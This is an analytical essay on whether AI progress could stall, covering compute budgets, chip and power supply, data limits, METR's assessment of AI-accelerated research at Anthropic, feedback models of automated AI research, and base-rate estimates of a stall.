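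Part of the extra money paid for longer training runs. Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months in around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). Beyond that length, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish with a better model. If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from five times a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches nearly the same rate from hardware alone. GPT-4's 2022 training system had about 24,000 chips, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in computing speed over four years, or 3.55 times a year.

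Longer training runs have helped to increase training compute, much as deeper pipelines helped to raise clock speeds in the 1990s. In both cases, engineers could tell in advance that the extra growth would run out. Once pipelining and cooling reached their limits, little else could raise clock speeds, but training compute would still more than triple every year after runs stopped getting longer.

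The companies' budgets can't grow at their present rate for much longer. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. Four more years at that rate would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $10 trillion, roughly a third of the present US economy. Chauncey Starr didn't make this kind of check when he extrapolated electricity's share of American energy use.

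In an August 2026 podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel and the industry analyst Dylan Patel discussed total AI investment of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. They considered whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. At its current growth rate, Anthropic alone would spend that much in a single year. Unless AI makes the economy itself much larger, spending growth has to slow before 2030, even if investors stay confident.

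Lenders could slow AI spending sooner. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and in November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. The warning doesn't tell us when a crisis might come, but it shows how spending could fall quickly while the technology is still improving.

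Airlines rejected Concorde, but AI's customers want more of it than they can get. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The 1973 oil shock is therefore a closer comparison than Concorde for how money could limit AI progress, because demand for energy was also strong until prices suddenly rose.

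### Chips and electricity

AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can make. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, it grew about sixfold. Total installed capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3x per year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but that average includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5x per year, installed capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

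Training runs can outgrow the world's chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If the five had 45% and their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's total grew 2.5 times, they would have 90% after one year. One company could sustain that growth for longer by taking share from the others. At those rates, OpenAI could go from 12.5% to 50% in two years, and the August podcast predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will outbid other buyers in roughly this way.

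A company can also give its largest training run more of the compute it already has. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that OpenAI uses a tenth of its research compute for training and the rest for experiments. Moving compute from experiments to training would keep the largest runs growing for a few years, but it would slow the search for better algorithms.

Using chips more efficiently makes up for some of the shortage. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, as Jason Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Building more factories takes longer. Even a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, according to a 2025 Epoch AI article on lead times.

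The chip supply resembles disk drives after 2010, when manufacturers relied on putting more disks in each drive. AI companies get most of their additional compute by buying more chips, while performance per dollar grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year. In disk drives, relying on more disks led to a slowdown that lasted more than a decade, but progress did not stall.

The most specific warnings have been about electricity. Access to power, rather than chips, could be the bottleneck by 2030, according to an analysis by the research firm Gartner described in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026). The largest AI site that Epoch AI knew of in 2025 needed around 300 megawatts. By November 2026 the largest were approaching a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use.

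The 2025 lead-times article argued that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer to build, but the evidence so far doesn't support that part of its argument. It predicted that Meta's Hyperion data centre would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times as much as the largest data centre of November 2026. The two dates may refer to different phases of the site. But Epoch AI also estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so construction time alone would not prevent further growth before 2030.

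Data centres and supersonic airliners both depend on permission from people who live nearby and gain little from them. But a training run is less tied to a place than a flight is, because a company can do it wherever power is available. Companies can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. Power shortages are therefore more likely to raise costs and delay projects than to stop growth everywhere at once.

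### Text and tasks

Human writing is the input with the clearest limit. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, developers increase model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so the text required grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released that year, on about 15 trillion tokens. If training datasets grow 2.2 times a year, they will be twenty times larger in a little under four years, reaching the limit in early 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* also predicts that scarce text will add to the effect of slower compute growth after that year.

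The limit on text most closely resembles the minimum thickness of the insulating layer in transistors. The calculation may well be right about text but wrong about AI progress as a whole. In 2024, for example, training in reasoning made up for smaller gains from pre-training.

Reasoning training also has limits. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes its successful approaches more likely. This works well in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

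The growth from scaling up reasoning training was always going to be temporary. Reasoning training began as a tiny part of a model's total compute, so developers could increase it many times over without larger budgets. Once it takes up half of the total, it can at most double before it can grow only as fast as the total does. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reasoning training used about as much compute as pre-training. If scaling up reasoning training had been the main reason for fast progress, growth in time horizons should have slowed during the following year. It did not, although other companies may have reached the same point later than xAI.

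Longer tasks also provide less feedback for the same amount of compute. If an agent's use of compute rises in proportion to the time a person would need, a task ten times as long yields a tenth as many successes and failures to learn from. With time horizons growing tenfold a year and the world's capacity to run agents growing 4.6-fold, the number of attempts companies could make at the longest tasks would fall by more than half every year. They could respond by scoring partial progress or by training on shorter tasks that teach the same skills. No AI company publishes how many checkable tasks it has or how quickly it is adding them, so outsiders can't estimate when companies will reach this limit.

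### If compute growth slows

Under OpenAI's spending plans, Whitfill and colleagues' model delays a one-month time horizon at 50% success by four years, to 2033. The delay at 80% success is seven years, because that milestone would come later even without a slowdown, so more of the growth needed to reach it happens after the slowdown begins. The model treats experimental compute as the only limit on better algorithms, so it leaves out any loop in which AI improves its own software. It also assumes that compute keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–30 rate and that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its historical pace.

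Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. Assuming diminishing returns to compute mattered far more, increasing the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The data slightly favour diminishing returns, but some of the apparent levelling-off arose because Llama 3.1's developers trained every size of model on the same text. Correcting for this made the relationship straighter.

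In METR's later results, the time horizon reached one week sooner than the model forecast. METR's revised estimate for o3, released in April 2025, is 121 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from there, it would have reached a working week in about October 2027, even with no slowdown in compute. It got there roughly a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of 3.6 months and nearly twice the growth rate. If the growth rates of compute and the time horizon were always proportional, training compute would have had to start growing about 23-fold a year, but it kept growing about fivefold.

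Something other than compute must therefore have sped the trend up. Possible causes include reasoning training, the change in METR's tasks, and AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's contribution is probably the main reason Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A fall in compute growth may still slow progress, as the model predicts. But the evidence for exact proportionality between the two came from years when both trends were steady, and that relationship has not held since.

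The table applies the proportional rule to the present pace anyway, as a rough guide to how much a slowdown in compute growth could matter. It starts from a one-week horizon that doubles every 3.6 months while compute grows fivefold a year.

| What happens to research compute | Growth per year | Doubling time of horizon (months) | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
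| Present trend continues | 5× | 3.6 | 7 | 20 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 4.5 | 9 | 26 |
| Growth falls to that of chip sales | 2.5× | 6.3 | 13 | 36 |
| Budgets stop growing | 1.5× | 14.5 | 30 | 82 |

The second row exaggerates the effect of a limit on training length, because experiments could keep growing as before. Even in the third row, the horizon would double faster than it did on average from 2019 to early 2025. Only the last row has a delay of many years, and it applies only if the companies stop increasing their spending altogether. All the delays would be longer if compute had diminishing returns.

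### Checkable and open-ended work

The inputs could also keep growing while AI improves mainly at the work that is easiest to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they question how much success at verifiable tasks reveals about performance on open-ended ones.

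METR's November update supports part of this view. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement and matter for AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had found earlier that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

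Epoch AI found a similar gap when it graded six models on its own staff's work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ considerably in how well they do useful work.

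Naam gives the largest estimate of the gap. At 80% success, the time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks for the best models of 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies about 12 minutes. The internal data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and the company agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Yet OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" in a September post with the same title, saying it can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

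Both claims can be true. A model may complete some days-long tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the short ones employees give it. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On an S-curve of the kind METR fits, with a β of 0.86, the impossible tasks alone make the measured horizon five times shorter. METR removes tasks it finds faulty, but employees don't test their requests in advance. Naam's ratio therefore probably overstates the difference in ability, though impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain the whole ratio.

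The gap between tasks with and without automatic checks may also not be widening. Within a year, METR's rating of the tests that models design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that staff considered none of the designs useful, and may mean only that the best ones are now close to acceptable. Even so, it is a clear improvement on a task with no automatic check. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the time horizons themselves differ greatly. AI forecasters have also nearly caught up with professionals on questions about world events, which can take months to resolve.

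Processor clock speeds rose faster for a few years after work per cycle levelled off. AI progress has similarly come to depend more on reasoning training, and time horizons have grown faster. But performance on open-ended tasks is still rising, whereas work per cycle had stopped improving. Related measures also grow at different rates in many trends that continue, so the gap between time horizons and open-ended performance is, on its own, a weak reason to expect a stall.

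It would be a stronger warning if several new generations of models completed ever longer checkable tasks but got no better at designing tests or choosing research directions. Forecasters may struggle to see this. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish, because experts must judge each result and they disagree. Progress on those tasks could therefore stop for a year or more while the best-known chart of AI progress kept rising.

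## Can AI that does AI research keep the trend going?

Over four decades, each doubling of chipmakers' research effort brought nearly five doublings of chip density. But denser chips could not design their successors, so research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire people. Progress in aircraft, disk drives and solar panels also depended on human researchers.

In AI, the product can do some of the research. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and they can then improve the software further. Whether this loop keeps speeding up progress depends on how much better the software gets each time research effort doubles.

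### The feedback equation

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress can describe this loop too. Let A be software quality, or how much work the software does with a given amount of compute, and let E be all research effort instead of only experimental compute:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here c is a constant, λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

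Now suppose AI does all the research. Effort is then the available compute multiplied by A, because better software gets more work out of each chip. With compute fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c′ · A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, the rate rises if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β) and falls if r is below 1.

Li and colleagues illustrate the first case with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the central estimates from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues. These give an r of 1.39, and each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If λ is half as large, r is 0.69 and each doubling takes 1.24 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes four months.

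| Time taken (months) | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.4 | 4.0 | 28 |
| All ten doublings | 16 | 40 | 126 |

The equation reaches infinity after 17 months if r is 1.39, but if r is 0.69, growth slows without ever stopping, and the tenth doubling takes more than two years.

Growth fades in the second case only because compute is fixed. If compute grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, software quality eventually grows r/(1−r) times as fast as compute. For an r of 0.69, that is about 2.2 times as fast as compute. Without the feedback, if research effort grew only in line with compute, software quality would grow 0.69 times as fast as compute. Feedback that is too weak to cause runaway growth can therefore still more than triple the pace of software progress, for as long as companies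 keep adding compute.

Ord presents λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the runaway growth disappears. λ could be higher if better software makes each AI researcher more able as well as cheaper to run. But nobody has measured λ for an AI workforce, and a fairly small error in it can move the forecast across the threshold.

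### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence from inside a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

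The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

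When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger. But the unreleased models that METR could include make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

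Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. Some well-informed people had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

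METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them. AI was still mostly helping people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life".

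*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where it had relied on redacted evidence but not what the evidence was.

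Outsiders can therefore partly examine the estimate of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Anthropic's own figures give some support for the overall pace. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. These estimates make a real acceleration likely, though Anthropic supplied the data for both.

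### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate how much more.

Cotra first measures capabilities by effective compute, which combines training compute and software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so the whole acceleration had to come from software. If training compute had supplied a third of the earlier progress, doubling the total would require software progress to rise from two-thirds of the old total to five-thirds, a factor of 2.5. If compute had supplied half, the factor would be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

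The next step assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, and that the two combine in a simple way:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute continues on its previous trend, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up that pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

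The feedback equation shows how important this last step is. Suppose AI gives researchers a one-time productivity boost that doubles the pace of software progress, and their productivity then grows at its old rate. With a β of about 1, the extra speed fades as the software pulls ahead of its old path, and disappears when the software is about twice as good as it would otherwise have been. The software keeps that lead, but sustaining a doubled pace for years would take AI help that keeps growing. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1.

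Cotra's tenfold gain in labour is equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more than having ten times as many employees. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same gain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That agrees with Cotra's result, but the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

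Other estimates are lower. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that this implied more than a twofold productivity gain for researchers, and guessed that a gain of about 3.5 times would be enough to double the overall pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

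A controlled experiment produced a smaller estimate, but for a narrower question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also covered only one task, whose result was easy to measure.

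Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each gain in labour must produce enough software progress to bring about the next one.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

Programming is the part of AI research that AI has taken over fastest. Researchers also need to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill they often call research taste. A researcher whose better choices halve the compute needed to reach a result has, in effect, doubled the compute available for experiments.

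*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

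Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Efficiency among the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the final result, measured against the experts and ignoring the models' compute use, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without a similar speed-up. Newer models therefore reach a good answer much sooner, but they are not surpassing the experts' best answers at a faster rate than before. A loop that has to keep finding better software needs both kinds of improvement.

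Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and gave the models a fixed problem, so the test doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. *rTaste* (2026) looked at experiments that leading models proposed after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but they tended to check the paper or extend it in ways many researchers would suggest, and few opened a new direction.

Even so, forecasts depend heavily on research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improving taste alone would produce runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that eight small tasks represent research at the largest AI companies and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

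### The limit set by experimental compute

Cotra's square-root formula has no upper limit: with enough labour, progress can become as fast as anyone likes. If researchers need compute to test their ideas and labour is a poor replacement for it, there is a limit. A more general formula covers both possibilities:

speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and C is experimental compute, each as a multiple of its former level. The value of ρ measures how well one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cotra's. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input increasingly determines the speed. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when labour increases and compute stays the same.

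| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the four cases differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. We therefore cannot tell from present data whether software progress could eventually become 4 or 32 times as fast. Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data have the same trouble estimating where growth will level off.

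In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two are good substitutes. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest AI models, adding labour or compute helps little without adding the other. The result depends mostly on whether small experiments are good enough. If an idea that works in a small model usually works in a large one, a company can test thousands of ideas with little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs. If many ideas fail only at full size, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

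Compute may already explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but experiments have a separate compute budget. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%.

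Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but chips are scarce, so the company may not have been able to add as much as it wanted. If it did, Cotra's calculation changes a lot. When labour and experimental compute grow together, making software progress two to three times as fast takes only two to three times as much of each, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Without more compute, it takes four to nine times as much labour. An acceleration that relied on extra compute is also harder to repeat, because a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other work to experiments.

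### How accelerating growth could end

If Chan and colleagues' estimates are right, ideas get harder to find much faster in AI software than they did in chips. Keeping a steady pace would take about 65% more research effort for each doubling of software quality, compared with roughly 15% for each doubling of chip density. AI that does AI research could still make progress accelerate, because each doubling of software quality would supply 100% more effort. But the margin is much smaller than it would have been for chips if they could have designed their successors.

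Some steps also stay slow no matter how many researchers there are. Suppose a new model takes eight months of work that AI can speed up and two months of training and testing that it cannot. If AI makes the eight months of work ten times as fast, the total falls from ten months to 2.8, and speeding up that work further could never bring the total below two months.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date. If each trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any date, and each adds a finite improvement. The equation with r above 1 reaches infinity only because it models improvements as continuous, which lets the trips become infinitely short. Li and colleagues also found that any fixed delay in the loop prevents infinite growth.

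A model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows the difference. AI researchers run on computers and double the computers' speed in two years. At the new speed, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, because people have to build the machines, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, each doubling takes three months, so speed grows sixteenfold each year.

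In this example, the minimum generation time ends the acceleration, but progress continues on a very fast exponential trend. Growth could stay faster than exponential if each pass through the loop brought a larger percentage improvement than the last. Slow steps are therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast of infinite progress by a certain month, but a weak reason to expect a stall. A stall would require a stronger limit, such as a ceiling on how good the software can get or a break in the loop.

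Generation times also differ between parts of the loop. It can take an AI only hours to rewrite the program that manages its tools, but training a new model may take months, and making a better chip requires a factory. The fast parts could improve quickly, run out of easy gains and then have to wait for the slow ones. From outside, that would look like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

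### The population forecast of 1960

The closest precedent for this loop is the growth of the human population. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of population estimates. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

The forecast of infinity was absurd, but the pattern behind it was real. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population growth had sped up over the last million years, and that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. As in the AI loop, research output increased the number of researchers.

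The hyperbola also stayed close to the actual population for decades. A simple version that passes through three billion people in 1960 and reaches infinity in November 2026 gives about 5.5 billion for 1990, when the world had 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 7.6 billion, when the actual figure was just over 6.1 billion. But the population growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. Someone who checked only the total could have thought the forecast was doing well more than 20 years after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

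Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop at the step where extra resources were supposed to produce more people. They had fewer because more of their children survived, women had more education and paid work, and contraception became widely available. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have fewer than 2.5 now. Harvests grew faster than the population, and science and technology kept advancing, so the slowdown didn't come from a shortage of food or ideas.

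The equivalent step in the AI loop is turning better software into more AI research. That also depends on a choice, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers. Li and colleagues show that diverting effort from research changes the threshold for runaway growth. With their values for λ and β, the acceleration disappears if the share of computing work that goes into research falls by about 18% each time software quality doubles. At that rate, research would have a little over half its original share after three doublings. The amount of research would still be growing, just as the population kept growing after the 1960s.

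AI companies have a stronger reason to reinvest than parents do, because a company that cuts research may lose customers to a competitor, while a family that has fewer children isn't displaced by a larger one. This competition makes a gradual, voluntary decline in research less likely while several companies are closely matched. Such a decline would be more likely if one company had a long lead, if serving customers became far more profitable than training better models, or if governments or the companies themselves agreed to limit automated research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down.

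The link between research effort and useful ideas could also break, and there is more direct evidence that this link is weak. Improvement in TasteVal's final scores has not sped up, and models in *rTaste* rarely proposed new directions. If automated researchers run many more experiments but produce few better ideas, each additional researcher will contribute less, even if companies keep reinvesting everything.

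In the 1960s a demographer could have seen the population loop weakening from births in richer countries, many of which had much smaller families than a century earlier. For AI, the comparable figures would be the share of compute that each leading company uses for research and the progress it gets in return. Outsiders have neither figure for Anthropic. The company redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

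## How much probability should a stall in AI progress get?

Published estimates relevant to this question range from 5% to more than 40%, but they refer to different events and periods. The event that matters for forecasts of automated AI research is a stall of at least two years that begins while people are still doing an essential part of the research. Slowdowns and saturated benchmarks do not count as stalls. Most of the estimates below cover the next three or four years.

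### As long again

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should by default expect it to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this Lindy's Law.

The reasoning starts from ignorance. Suppose a trend has lasted T years and we know nothing else about it. We are as likely to be looking at it early in its life as late, so the share of its life that has passed, u, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its total life is T/u. It ends within the next t years if T/u is less than T + t, which means that u is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

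t/(T + t)

When t equals T, this gives 50%, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old, and gets a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within two years. The chance that it ends within three years is 30%.

The start date makes a large difference, and so does the choice of clock.

| When the trend began | Length so far | Ends within two years | Ends within three years |
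|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 years | 13% | 18% |
| 2017 (Alexander's earliest date) | 9 years | 18% | 25% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 30% |
| 2024 (the recent faster trend) | 2 years | 50% | 60% |
| 2019, counted in doublings of the time horizon | 16 doublings | 29% | 38% |

The 2024 row is less alarming than it looks, because the end of the faster trend might only be a slowdown, with time horizons going back to doubling every seven months. Alexander's version of the rule forecasts when a trend will change shape, which includes speeding up. If a third of all possible endings are stalls, the 30% in the table becomes a 10% chance of a stall.

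The rule also assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment, but people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become famous or seems to be faltering. Alexander recommends the rule only where nobody can model the process, which is only partly true of AI. Forecasters know a good deal about the construction and cost of data centres, but much less about why larger training runs keep producing better models.

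### Four percent a year

The AI Impacts collection of past plateaus implies a lower probability of a stall. It contains 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years each, or about 460 years in total. Progress therefore stopped about once every 26 years, a hazard rate of 3.9% a year. If that rate is constant, a trend has an 89% chance (0.961³) of surviving three more years, compared with 70% under Lindy's Law.

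Eighteen stops are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are consistent with anything from about 2.3% to 6.2% a year, or a three-year risk of 7% to 17%. The true rate for technology in general is probably towards the low end, because AI Impacts' choice of trends favoured pauses.

The two methods disagree because Lindy's Law treats a young trend as fragile. Under it, the hazard rate is 1/T, or 14% a year for a trend that is seven years old, and it falls to 3.9% only after 26 years. We can combine the methods by assuming that every technology has its own constant hazard rate, and that these rates vary widely around an average of 3.9% (following an exponential distribution). A trend that has already lasted T years is then more likely to be one of the durable ones, and its chance of ending within t years is

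t/(26 + T + t)

For AI this is 3/36, or 8%. Replacing the 26 with zero, which amounts to learning nothing from other technologies, gives Lindy's Law again.

Neither method would have helped much with processors. In 2001, 30 years after the first microprocessor, Lindy's Law gave clock speed a 9% chance of stalling within three years, and the constant rate gave 11%. Both methods gave nearly the same figures for the number of transistors on a chip. Clock speed stalled within those three years, while transistor counts kept doubling. Engineers could have predicted this difference in 2001 from the limits on pipelining, voltage and cooling, which neither formula includes.

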